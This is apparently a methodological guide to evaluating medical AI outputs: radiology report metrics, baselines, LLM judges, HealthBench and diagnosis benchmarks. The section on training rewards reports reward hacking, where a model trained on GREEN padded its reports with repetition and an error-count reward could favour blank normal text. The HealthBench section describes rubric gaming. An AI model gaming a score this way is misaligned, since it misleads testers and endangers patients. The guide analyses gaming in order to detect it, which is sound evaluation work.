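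*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave radiologists 624 machine-written chest X-ray reports, three for each of 208 studies. Across all 624 reports, GREEN had a Kendall's tau of −0.18 with the number of significant errors the radiologists found. If there were no ties, GREEN would have ordered 59% of the pairs of reports as the radiologists did. The correlations for ROUGE (−0.04), BERTScore (−0.03), RadGraph F1 (−0.01) and BLEU (+0.03) were indistinguishable from zero. CheXbert's was slightly but measurably positive (+0.07), so reports with higher CheXbert scores tended to have more errors.

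The order changed when Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same study. BLEU went from +0.03 to −0.15 and BERTScore from −0.03 to −0.16, close to GREEN's −0.20. Pooling reports from different studies mixes the quality of a report with the difficulty of the patient. A normal X-ray needs a short report, which offers few chances for error, while a very sick patient needs a long one. In ReXVal, an older set in which six radiologists counted errors in 200 reports, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, found a tau of 0.55 between report length alone and error count. CheXbert F1 has a further problem with normal patients, because when neither report contains a positive label there is nothing to match, and some software gives a perfect report a score of 0. This may explain the wrong direction in the pooled figures.

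The effect can be large, as it is for ROUGE-L. Baharoon and colleagues calculated its tau on ReXVal across 50 different patients at a time and found 0.54 to 0.67 in the right direction. Schwartz and colleagues compared only reports on the same X-ray and found a tau of 0.004. The two analyses counted slightly different errors, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Testers comparing two models should look for the same-study figure, because they give both models the same patients.

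Even that figure depends on the reports in the test. These are some of the results from ReXVal, where 50% would be chance:

| Measure | Pairs on the same X-ray ordered as radiologists did |
|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 73.9% |
| RadFact | 72.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 65.3% |
| CheXbert F1 | 59.3% |
| BERTScore | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 50.2% |
| BLEU-4 | 45.1% |

BLEU did well on same-study comparisons in RadEval but worse than chance in ReXVal. ReXVal uses real reports on other patients, chosen because they scored highly on BLEU or one of three other measures. The RadEval reports came from three report-writing models and are closer to what a tester will have to score, but BLEU's RadEval result is based on only 89 of the 208 studies.

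A total can also hide which types of error a measure detects. In RadEval's same-study comparisons, CheXbert had a tau of −0.50 against missed findings, compared with −0.25 for GREEN. No measure correlated reliably with false findings. A team mainly concerned with missed findings could therefore find a simple labeller like CheXbert very informative, even though it looks useless in the pooled ranking.

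Another way to test a measure is to plant errors in good reports. Yang and colleagues damaged 2,448 reports at five levels, and their RadSEM measure put all five versions in the right order for 82% of them. RadSEM breaks reports into single findings and does not match statements that contradict each other. It scored a reworded sentence above one with the opposite meaning in 597 of 599 cases. Baharoon and colleagues wrote 30 test cases with three chest radiologists. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10, CheXbert 8, RadGraph 5, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L 2. Only CRIMSON and GREEN passed any of the three cases about wrong locations, and both passed all three. Such tests are good at exposing measures that miss a left-right swap, but they are weaker evidence for the top-scoring measure, because in both studies the same team designed the measure and the test.

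### RadMatch, step by step

RadMatch produces a list of errors that a radiologist can check one by one. It uses a language model for most of the work and fixed rules for the rest:

1. Extract the findings. The model splits each report into single findings, normal ones included. For each it records whether the finding is normal or abnormal, the side, any change since an earlier scan and any measurements.
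2. Match the findings. A second request groups findings that concern the same problem in the same organ. One finding can match several, so "bilateral effusions" matches a left and a right effusion. A wrong side does not prevent a match, so it counts as one error instead of a missed finding plus a false one.
3. Grade each match on ten attributes: status (normal or abnormal), location within the organ, side, extent, severity grade, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change over time and measurement. A difference is major if it would change management and minor if the report is partly right.
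4. Assign a significance tier. The tiers are critical, urgent, notable and routine, adapted from the American College of Radiology's guidance on how quickly a finding needs action. The reason for the scan matters. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor ordered the scan to look for one.
5. Count the errors in the three upper tiers. These include missed findings, abnormal findings that the reference does not support, and matches with a major difference.

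In the example, the nodule has no match and the effusion has a major difference in side, so there are two significant errors. The reworded report has no significant errors.

RadMatch's developers tested it on CT using 100 reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. A language model rewrote each report three times and planted up to seven errors per version, all meant to be significant. Two radiologists, who did not know which errors the model had planted, read all 300 versions and logged 1,582 errors in total. They rated only 29% of these as significant. They also disagreed more about which errors were significant (tau of 0.40) than about how many errors there were (0.69).

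*RadMatch* reports a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists on significant errors, against 0.35 for CRIMSON. This does not make RadMatch a better judge than a radiologist, because the personal thresholds of both radiologists add noise when they are compared with each other, while only one radiologist's threshold adds noise in a comparison with RadMatch. On the count of all errors, RadMatch reached 0.53, clearly below the 0.69 between radiologists. On the 624 RadEval reports, it reached 0.52 for significant errors, more than twice the score of the best earlier measure.

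The developers also had three radiologists audit 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, with reports from 13 real models. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the counted errors. They agreed less with the significance ratings, lowering 25 of the 100 errors that RadMatch had rated significant and raising only 10 others. The audit probably overstates RadMatch's accuracy somewhat, because each radiologist saw its decision before judging it, and only one radiologist reviewed each study.

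The five steps make the error count easier to check but not more accurate. When the developers asked the same language model for the number of significant errors in a single request, its counts agreed with radiologists' counts about as well on most tests, and better on the count of all errors in the CT set (0.66 against 0.53). With the record that the five steps provide, a tester can look up which finding led to an error, have a radiologist overrule it, and separate missed findings from false ones.

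### A fixed normal text as the baseline

A trivial baseline gives every patient the same normal report, so it makes no false claims about disease but misses every abnormality. *RadMatch* scores 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models against this baseline, using a normal report written for each of seven public datasets.

In 38 of 41 runs on four datasets, CT models' reports had significantly more errors than the fixed text, by up to 3.2 per report. Only NV-Reason-CT (1.67 errors per report) and nnFoundationViT (1.91) beat the fixed text (2.11), and only on CT-RATE. HoloCT did not beat the fixed text on any dataset, although it beat the pipeline of specialised models at finding and outlining abnormalities. Chest X-ray models did better, but they beat the fixed text in only 6 of 30 runs.

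The CT models found at most 38% of significant findings and added 0.4 to 3.2 false ones per report. Some of the false findings seem to come from what the models usually report instead of from the scan. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, in 57% of patients whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference didn't. Merlin, an abdominal CT model, reported a removed womb in 86% of patients whose reference described a prostate.

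The reference may be incomplete, so some "false" findings could be real ones that the radiologist left out. The developers calculated that 43% to 69% of the "false" findings would have to be real for the best model to match the fixed text on two of the datasets. A share that high seems unlikely.

The baseline is also needed to interpret a good score. On IU-Xray, a public set of mostly normal chest X-rays, the best model averaged 0.37 significant errors per report, almost the same as the fixed text's 0.38. On Merlin-CT, the fixed text averaged 5.34.

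In the invented example, the 1,000 reference reports contain 800 significant findings, including the 80 nodules. The fixed text misses all 800, an average of 0.8 errors per report. The model reports 300 correctly, misses 500 and adds 400 false ones, an average of 0.9 errors per report. By this count, the hospital's radiologists would be better off starting from the fixed text.

But the count gives missed and false findings equal weight. A radiologist who checks the draft against the scan can delete a false finding in seconds, while a missed one may go unnoticed. If a missed finding is k times as harmful as a false one, the total harm is 800k for the fixed text and 500k + 400 for the model, so the model is better when k is above about 1.33. A hospital could reasonably choose a k above or below that. The testers should therefore report missed and false findings separately and agree on k with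 the radiologists before the test, as with the action threshold for screening.

### When a measure becomes a training reward

A report-writing model trained to raise its score on a particular measure may do so without writing better reports. *RadMatch* describes a case in which researchers used GREEN as the reward, and it favoured reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition. The GREEN formula is a likely reason. A report with two matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.50. If repeating the two correct statements makes the grader count four matches, the score rises to 0.67.

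RadMatch counts only errors, so padding a report does not improve its score. But in the invented example, deleting every abnormal finding from the model's reports would reduce the errors from 0.9 to 0.8 per report, so a model trained on the error count alone could learn to write the normal text.

Combining measures makes them harder to game. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a chest X-ray model, UniRG-CXR, on a weighted mix of BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. In a second stage they added a reward for fewer errors, as counted by a language model, and penalised the model for drifting far from its state after the first stage. Versions trained on a single measure improved on that measure but did worse overall. Without the error reward, the number of clinical errors did not steadily fall.

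UniRG-CXR's high scores on the measures it was trained to improve still needed an independent check. Four radiologists compared it with three other models on reports from a public test set. They found an average of 2.49 errors per report for UniRG-CXR, 2.58 for GPT-5, a general model, and 3.11 for MedVersa. UniRG-CXR had the fewest errors of the four models, but only slightly fewer than GPT-5.

Testers who did not train the model can look for gaming by comparing the length of its reports with that of the references, scoring it on a measure that its developers did not use in training, or scoring an empty report. When Schwartz and colleagues tested an empty report on 150 chest X-rays, it scored better than MAIRA-2's report on 1% to 91% of the studies, depending on the measure. A measure that often gives an empty report the better score is a poor choice, however well it correlates with radiologists'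 judgments.

### Scoring without a reference

All of these measures need a radiologist's report, which does not yet exist when a model drafts one. RadRef, which Schwartz and colleagues published in November 2026, uses the X-ray instead. An image-reading model, MedGemma-27B, answers two opposite questions about each of 69 possible findings, for instance whether there is an effusion and whether the chest is free of one. Averaging the answers cancels a tendency to always answer "yes". A second model describes the image five times without prompting, which raises the probability of findings it mentions often. A language model then notes whether the drafted report asserts, denies or leaves out each finding.

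RadRef scores each finding using p, the probability that the finding is present. Asserting the finding scores p − 0.75, denying it scores 0.25 − p, and leaving it out scores 0. In one published case, p was 0.80 for an effusion, 0.36 for widening in the middle of the chest and 0.02 for a pneumothorax. Asserting the effusion scores 0.05, asserting the widening scores −0.39 and denying the pneumothorax scores 0.23. RadRef then weights these scores by each finding's relevance to the reason for the scan and by how certain the image model is, and divides their total by the highest total possible for that X-ray.

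On ReXVal, RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs of reports on the same X-ray. It ordered 73.1% of those pairs as radiologists did, close to GREEN's 73.9%, but its figure drops to 64.3% with half credit for ties. On 100 newer reports written by models, its agreement on missed findings was 64% with one radiologist and 53% with the other. Its agreement on false findings was near chance with both. A separate count of claims that strongly contradict the image did better on false findings.

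RadRef can find an abnormality that both the model and the radiologist left out, which no comparison of two texts can do. But it does not check the side, severity or change over time of a finding, and it cannot score findings outside its list. In the example, it would give the wrong report full credit for the effusion on the wrong side. It also depends on the image model being right. If the tested model is closely related to the image model, the two may share mistakes, which RadRef would score as correct. It is therefore better suited to monitoring between full tests than to the full tests themselves. Other ways of using language models to grade text without a reference have their own biases.

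### Blinded comparison with clinicians' reports

Every automatic measure treats the reference report as correct. In a blinded reader comparison, radiologists can instead rate a model's report above a colleague's. They see the scan with both reports, in random order and in the same format, without knowing who wrote which.

At the 2025 meeting of the American College of Radiology, 113 radiologists made 2,840 blinded evaluations of 117 reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results*. Harrison.ai, which makes one of the models, writes in *Domain beats generalist where it counts* that the radiologists found its reports acceptable 65.4% of the time and those by radiologists 79.6%. Without the human reports, a reader might have compared 65.4% with 100%. Each report received about 24 evaluations, so the test covers far fewer patients than 2,840 suggests.

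Zhou and colleagues compared MedVersa's reports with human-written ones. MedVersa's matched or beat the human reports in 71% of cases overall and were better in 95% of normal studies, so the overall figure depends heavily on the share of normal studies. If half of the studies had been normal, MedVersa could have matched or beaten the human report in at most 47% of the abnormal ones. A reader study should report results for normal and abnormal scans separately and include enough abnormal scans to support a conclusion about them.

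Readers also differ. The four radiologists in Liu and colleagues' study had an overall agreement of 0.54, so testers need several readers per report and a measure of how far they agree. A preference doesn't show why one report is better, and readers may prefer a fluent report that misses a nodule to a clumsy but complete one. Readers should therefore log each error and its significance as well as rate the report, as they did in that study. UniRG-CXR's reports averaged 0.29 significant false findings and 0.88 significant omissions, and these figures are a better guide to the risk to patients than its overall rating of 3.92 out of 5.

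Blinding works only if readers can't recognise the machine's style. In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) asked four physicians and five trainees whether each of 100 English and French medical reports was written by a person or by the language model Phi-4. With the formatting removed, they were right 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. A trained classifier was right 98% of the time. The readers' low accuracy is reassuring for reader comparisons, since it means the blinding mostly held.

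Rouhizadeh and colleagues' experiment does not establish their more worrying conclusion, that clinicians' review alone is no longer a reliable safeguard against AI errors. A reviewer can notice that a report puts an effusion on the wrong side without knowing who wrote it, and a classifier that recognises machine writing does not measure whether the report is correct. The reports were also written from tidy data that another language model had extracted from the original human reports, an easier task than working from a scan or a messy patient record. To find out what reviewers notice, testers would have to plant known errors in drafts, give the drafts to radiologists under normal time pressure and count how many errors remain in the signed reports.

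### Which measure to use

No measure suits every report, and most of the evidence comes from English chest X-ray reports from the United States. Where a measure has not been validated, testers can run a small validation themselves. They can have two radiologists count the errors in about 100 reports, with at least two reports per patient, and check whether the measure ranks each patient's reports in the same order as the radiologists' error counts do.

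| Situation | Suggested measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports in English | RadMatch or CRIMSON | CRIMSON ignores omitted normal statements, even when they answer the doctor's question |
| Chest or abdominal CT reports in English | RadMatch, with missed and false findings shown separately | It rates too many errors as significant |
| MRI, ultrasound or other body regions | RadMatch with new examples that radiologists have reviewed | It needs a validation on local reports |
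| Reports in other languages | Radiologists' error counts on a sample, then an LLM-based measure if it agrees with them | Translation may introduce its own errors |
| Discharge letters and other non-radiology documents | Error counts by clinicians | The radiology measures do not cover these documents |
| Frequent checks during development | GREEN, with CheXbert labels for omissions on chest X-rays | GREEN rewards repetition, and CheXbert ignores sides |
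| No reference report yet | RadRef, for chest X-rays only | It does not check the side or severity |
| Final decision before clinical use | RadMatch on all reports, plus a blinded reader comparison on a random subset | The subset needs enough abnormal scans |

Cost and computing time are rarely reasons to fall back on BLEU or ROUGE. RadMatch runs with an open model on two consumer graphics cards, so reports do not have to leave the hospital. It needs about 50 seconds per CT report, or 4 seconds with 32 requests in parallel, so the 1,000 invented reports would take about 14 hours, or about one hour in parallel. Seven of the eight models that the developers tried, open and commercial, gave similar agreement with radiologists on CT. The exception was the smallest, MedGemma 1.5 4B, with a tau of 0.17. Testers should publish the versions of the measure and the model behind it, because a change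 in either can move the score even when the reports stay the same.

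## Using language models to grade free-text answers

GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch each use a language model to compare findings, but only in radiology reports. A clinical model may also write visit notes, discharge summaries, replies to patients and answers to doctors' open questions, and there are many good ways to write each one. Suppose the invented model also writes a letter to the referring doctor of each of the 1,000 patients. No answer key can list every good wording, and clinicians cannot reread 1,000 letters each time the developer changes the model. An LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's free text, can grade all the letters after each change.

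Testers don't need a language model to judge yes/no, multiple-choice or numerical answers, because a fixed rule is cheaper and gives the same result every time. MedHELM uses language model judges for 13 of its 37 benchmarks. Running GPT-4o mini through the whole suite cost at most $39, while grading its free-text answers cost up to $766.

### Four ways to set up a judge

| Design | What happens to the smoker's letter | Weak point |
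|---|---|---|
| One judge with a rubric (a written list of criteria) | The judge checks each criterion or gives marks from 1 to 5 | The habits of one model decide the score |
| Jury | Several models grade the letter separately, and the testers average the marks or take a majority vote | The models can share a blind spot, which voting does not remove |
| Pairwise preference | The judge reads two letters and picks the better one | The winner may still be unsafe, and the order of the letters can sway the choice |
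| Checklist of key facts | Clinicians list what the letter must contain, and the judge looks for each item | Nobody notices an omission that is not on the list |

Testers can combine these designs, for instance by giving a jury a checklist. They can write one rubric for a whole task or a new one for every case. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a test outside medicine in which case-specific rubrics worked better than general ones, but the case-specific ones take far more of the clinicians' time.

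### MedHELM's jury

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* describes a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rates an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the mean of the nine ratings. To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same three scales, with at least two clinicians per answer. The answers were 31 visit notes based on doctor-patient conversations and 25 replies to patients' questions.

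MedHELM's developers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers and not from disagreement between the raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. They first rescaled each rater's marks to the same average and spread, so a rater who is always one point harsher than the others does not lower the ICC. They then treated the jury as one rater and the clinicians' average as another:

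ICC = (variation between answers − leftover variation) / variation between answers

The leftover variation is what remains when the two raters order the answers differently. For two raters whose marks have the same spread, this formula equals 2r / (1 + r), where r is the ordinary correlation between them. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the full set:

| ICC with clinicians | All 56 answers | 31 visit notes | 25 replies to patients |
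|---|---|---|---|
| LLM jury | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.69) | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05 to 0.67) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0 to 0.63) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Another clinician | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The jury's ICC of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31, and its confidence interval overlaps almost completely with BERTScore's. Fifty-six answers are enough to conclude that the jury probably agrees with clinicians more than expected by chance, but too few to establish that it beats BERTScore. Separating an ICC of 0.47 from one of 0.44 would probably take thousands of answers. On visit notes the jury did worse than ROUGE-L, which only measures shared words, though with 31 notes that difference may also be noise.

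The developers conclude that the jury agreed with clinicians more closely than clinicians agreed with each other, but the comparison favoured the jury. They compared the jury with the average of several clinicians, which is steadier than any one of them. They compared clinicians with each other in pairs, including pairs with as few as two answers in common.

Matching clinicians who agree this weakly is probably not enough for a judge. Clinicians' disagreements are partly random, so averaging over more clinicians reduces them, but a judge biased toward long answers makes the same mistake every time, and repeated runs don't remove it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, attribute the jury's small lead to greater consistency, not better judgment.

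Weak agreement can also mean that the grading question is too vague. A mark from 1 to 5 for completeness depends heavily on each judge's own standards. For clarity, by contrast, all three MedHELM judges gave nearly every answer full marks, with averages between 4.74 and 4.97, so a third of each jury score hardly varies.

### HealthBench and the case for short answers

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 with a separate rubric for every case. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and that the model under test replies to the last message. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points, and GPT-4.1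 grades whether the reply meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible (*TheraAgent*, 2026).

Suppose the invented smoker asks a model whether the spots on the scan are cancer. A rubric might give 8 points for explaining that the larger spot needs prompt tests, 5 for urging the patient to keep the PET appointment, and −7 for promising that the spots are harmless. A reply that explains the need for tests but also promises that the spots are harmless scores (8 − 7) / 13, or about 8%.

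To check the grader, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 29,511 combinations of a reply and a criterion, usually from two physicians each. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. The rate was 28.0% when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but 13.4% when the medical question had no settled answer, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Testers can therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, but only a little, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

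Two graders can agree with physicians about equally well and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B as the grader. Gemma's agreement with physicians (a macro F1 of 0.698) was close to GPT-4.1's published figure of 0.709, and slightly better than physicians' agreement with each other (0.672). Yet gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher with Gemma as the grader, and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench's hard cases. The size of the gap also varied with the type of criterion, so a fixed correction would not remove it. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grader.

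MedHELM's developers object that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious replies. A longer reply is more likely to meet criteria that give points for including something. Such replies may suit a patient who asks once and gets no follow-up, but a busy doctor may want two sentences. Developers can also easily train models to score well on these rubrics. *ClinAlign* (2026) includes a prompt that shows GPT-5.1 the rubric and asks it to write training answers that satisfy as many items as possible. A model trained on such answers may learn to cover a list instead of choosing what matters.

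Negative points partly answer this objection because they let physicians penalise padding and needless alarm, but they cover only the faults that a physician thought of when writing the rubric. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 version for clinicians' questions, addresses the problem more directly. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and its length-adjusted score. The adjustment should remove most of the reward for padding, although it may also penalise a long reply to a question that needs one. The model still writes only one reply per case, so the newer version does not test the back-and-forth that MedHELM's developers also found missing.

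### Checking for key facts

Language models used as judges are much better at spotting a wrong statement than a missing one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made of a sound note and a copy with one planted error. Designs were rated by how reliably they scored the flawed copy lower, where 0.5 is chance. They reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the copy contained an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Better wording, voting and automatic prompt tuning did not produce usable detection of missing facts, so adding more judges is unlikely to solve the problem. In published audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Physicians in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, which suggests that the weakness is specific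 to the model judges.

Fox and colleagues think judges miss omissions because the question "is anything missing?" gives them nothing to look for. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. So even the first version missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions.

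MedFactEval grades discharge summaries against a list of facts chosen by clinicians. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) studied 30 hospital patients. For each patient, senior physicians chose three facts that a summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Ten language models then voted on whether an AI-written summary contained each fact. For the invented smoker, the list could be the 9 mm nodule on the right, the 7 mm nodule on the left and the PET scan. A well-written letter that calls the left lung clear would still fail on one of the three.

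Seven physicians made the same checks on 60 summaries from two AI systems. The jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81 for the first system (95% interval 0.66 to 0.92) and 0.75 for the second (0.59 to 0.88). On the first system, a single physician's kappa with the other six averaged 0.67. Grolleau and colleagues conclude that the jury is no worse than one physician, allowing a margin of 0.10. The evidence for this is good on the first system but borderline on the second, where the jury's kappa was 0.02 higher than a single physician's and the interval for the difference (−0.11 to 0.15) extends just beyond the margin.

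The method works well for comparing versions of a product. GPT-4o's summaries contained 48% of the key facts when it wrote them in one step and 65% when it revised a draft note by note. But three facts cover little of a hospital stay, and a summary with all three could still omit an allergy. The physicians also chose the facts from the original discharge summary, so a fact that its author forgot is unlikely to be on the list. Such gaps may be common. Fox and colleagues compared 98 human-written notes from two public collections with the conversations behind them and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. One of the collections is ACI-Bench, the source of MedHELM's 31 visit notes.

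### PsychiatryBench's mixed scoring

*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as judge for only part of its test. Its 5,188 items come from psychiatry textbooks and casebooks and cover 11 tasks. Multiple-choice answers are scored by accuracy. Sorting cases into diagnostic categories is scored by F1 and by the share of cases with exactly the right set of labels. Llama 3.3 70B scores open answers, such as management plans, from 0 to 100 for similarity to the textbook answer.

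The judge's scores separate the models less well than the answer keys do. On the 56 open questions about how to approach a case, 14 of the 15 models scored between 86.7 and 90.2, while on the exam questions the 15 scores ranged from 65.3 to 80.4. Most models may be equally good at approaching a case, or the judge's scores may miss real differences between their answers. Only psychiatrists' marks could show which is true, and Fouda and colleagues agree that their benchmark still needs them.

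Llama 3.3 was also one of the 15 models, so it graded its own answers. It doesn't seem to have favoured them much, since its average score ranked 13th on the seven tasks it judged and 14th on the three tasks with an answer key.

### Known biases

**Length.** *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites a study in which clinical judges sometimes preferred AI-written answers to human ones, partly because of their length and style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a general study, most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

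*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out that models from one family often have similar training data and the same gaps in knowledge, so a judge may accept a mistake made by a model from its own family. All three of MedHELM's judges were also among the nine models under test. It is less clear whether judges prefer answers from their own family, and *Judging the Judges* found no uniform pattern. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* proposes testing for this preference by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the judge. However, its blinded physician review is still incomplete, and without such a review a tester cannot tell whether a judge is biased or its family gave the better answer.

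According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of the field, judges can reward fluent text that contains factual errors, and can mistake tidy organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for credibility. The invented smoker's letter might state firmly that the nodule has grown since the previous scan when there was no previous scan. A judge without the patient's records could not detect this error, so testers should give the judge the same source documents that the model had.

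Language models acting as judges tend to avoid the ends of a scale, though *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from outside medicine. Yes/no criteria avoid this problem.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that these biases can distort comparisons between models even when overall agreement with physicians looks high.

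### Validating a judge on local data

Suppose the testers draw 200 of the invented model's letters. Clinicians and a judge check each letter for four kinds of error:

| Error (invented) | Letters with the error | Found by the judge | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed fact missing | 20 | 4 | 6 | 89% | 0.21 |
| Unsupported fact added | 20 | 17 | 5 | 96% | 0.79 |
| Wrong size or dose | 10 | 9 | 4 | 97.5% | 0.77 |
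| Wrong side | 10 | 8 | 2 | 98% | 0.79 |
| All 800 checks | 60 | 38 | 17 | 95% | 0.63 |

The judge misses 16 of the 20 omissions, despite an overall agreement of 95% and a kappa of 0.63. Its agreement on omissions is 89%, which is lower than the 90% a program would score by never reporting one. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites a real study in which a judge's raw agreement with people on missing content was also 89%. That figure means little unless we know what share of the answers had something missing.

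A validation that would expose such a judge could go as follows:

1. **Sample real answers.** Draw about 200 per task from the models under test, and include weak answers as well as good ones. With 200 answers, the interval around MedHELM's 0.47 would have been roughly 0.30 to 0.60.
2. **Have at least two clinicians grade each answer blind.** They should not know which model wrote it or what the judge decided. At three minutes per letter, two clinicians need about 20 hours in total. Give them a written rubric for how serious each error is. Two language models that graded the importance of the same facts without one had a kappa of 0.18 in Fox and colleagues' study, and a pair that used one reached 0.66, though on a different set of facts.
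3. **Calculate agreement separately for each task and type of error.** Report it next to the agreement between the clinicians.
4. **Plant errors in good answers.** Delete the left-sided nodule from one letter, change 5 mg to 50 mg in another and swap "right" for "left" in a third. To measure a detection rate near 80% to within 10 points, the testers need about 60 errors of each type. Someone must check that a deleted fact is really gone, because notes repeat themselves. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of their attempts failed the check. The judge should see one letter at a time, as it will in use, and the set should include unaltered letters to measure false alarms.
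5. **Test for bias.** Pad some letters with true but useless sentences and rewrite others in a more confident tone. Neither change should raise the score.
6. **Use a judge from a different family than the tested models.** Regrade a subset with a judge from another family, and check whether the models keep their order.
7. **Run the judge at least three times on the same answers.** Report how many verdicts change.
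8. **Freeze the judge's version, prompt and cut-off.** Set the cut-off on separate local letters. In Fox and colleagues' study, no cut-off from the benchmark worked on notes from commercial products.

The testers should decide before they start how many planted errors the judge must catch. If it misses too many of one type, clinicians can grade that type on a random subset of letters while the judge grades the other types. In the invented example, clinicians would grade omissions. Alternatively, they could write a checklist of key facts for the 50 patients with nodules, and the testers could then repeat the planted-error test with the judge using the checklist.

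## Scoring diagnoses and differential diagnoses

A diagnosis is much shorter than a letter, and some patients have a confirmed answer to score it against. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 invented patients have a confirmed final diagnosis and that the model gives the correct one for 85 of them (95% interval 77% to 91%). A program that gave every patient the most common diagnosis would be right for only 10 of the 100.

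The score of 85 depends on how the testers asked for a diagnosis. They can offer a set of options, ask for one diagnosis in free text, or ask for a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. A model can do well in one format and poorly in another.

### Choosing from a set of options

Multiple-choice answers can be scored without a judge, but the options give the model help it would not have with a real patient, and their order can change its answer. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured the effect of order with 436 cases from a teaching library for trainee pathologists. Each case has several microscope images of one lesion and ten possible diagnoses, including a classic look-alike where one exists. The researchers asked every question ten times, with the right answer in a different position each time.

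The four proprietary models chose the right diagnosis 57% to 78% of the time on average, but they were right under all ten orderings in only 32% to 62% of cases. GPT-5.6-luna scored lowest on both measures, at 57.3% and 31.9%. In the 68.1% of cases that it got wrong at least once, it picked the right option in about 37% of the orderings. A test with a single ordering would have counted those answers as correct.

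Requiring ten right answers out of ten is harsh, because a model with an independent 95% chance of being right each time would pass only 60% of cases. The average therefore better estimates how often one multiple-choice answer will be right, and the stricter score shows how many right answers do not depend on the order of the options. When given no options, the four models named the exact diagnosis in 30% to 61% of cases, which is close to the range of their scores when they had to be right in all ten orderings.

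The wrong options a test offers also matter. When the proprietary models erred on a question that included a classic look-alike, they picked it 33% to 45% of the time, compared with about 15% if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. Randomly chosen wrong options would have made the test easier and missed the confusions that matter to pathologists.

### From options to free text

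Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, compared the formats within one specialty. Their Bones and Joints (B&J) benchmark has 1,245 questions in seven tasks. Two of the tasks come from Chinese medical exams and the other five from 203 real patients at eight hospitals. These are some of the results for 17 models, 11 of which can read images:

| Task | Questions | Format | Accuracy |
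|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling knowledge | 129 | Five options | GPT-4o 86.8% |
| Interpreting a clinical note | 101 | Five options | GPT-4o 95.0%, MedGPT 96.0% |
| Interpreting an X-ray, CT or MRI image | 203 | Five options | Image-reading models 20% to 40% |
| Naming the diagnosis | 203 | Free text | Best image-reading models under 60%, MedGPT 83.3% |
| Planning treatment | 203 | Free text | Best image-reading models under 60%, DeepSeek-R1 53.3% |
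| Explaining the diagnosis, and explaining the treatment | 203 each | Free text | GPT-4o 3.9% on treatment |

Wang and colleagues interpret the fall from over 90% to under 60% as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But the image changed along with the format. MedGPT and DeepSeek-R1 cannot read images, so they received the radiologist's report instead, and MedGPT fell only from 96.0% on notes to 83.3% on open diagnosis. The images therefore probably caused much of the drop in the image-reading models. On the multiple-choice image questions, these models scored at most 20 points above the 20% expected from guessing. When Wang and colleagues paired each patient's notes with an image of the wrong body part, GPT-4o detected the mismatch 8.8% of the time.

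All of these models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform. The design is still useful, although a cleaner version would test models on the same patients with and without answer options.

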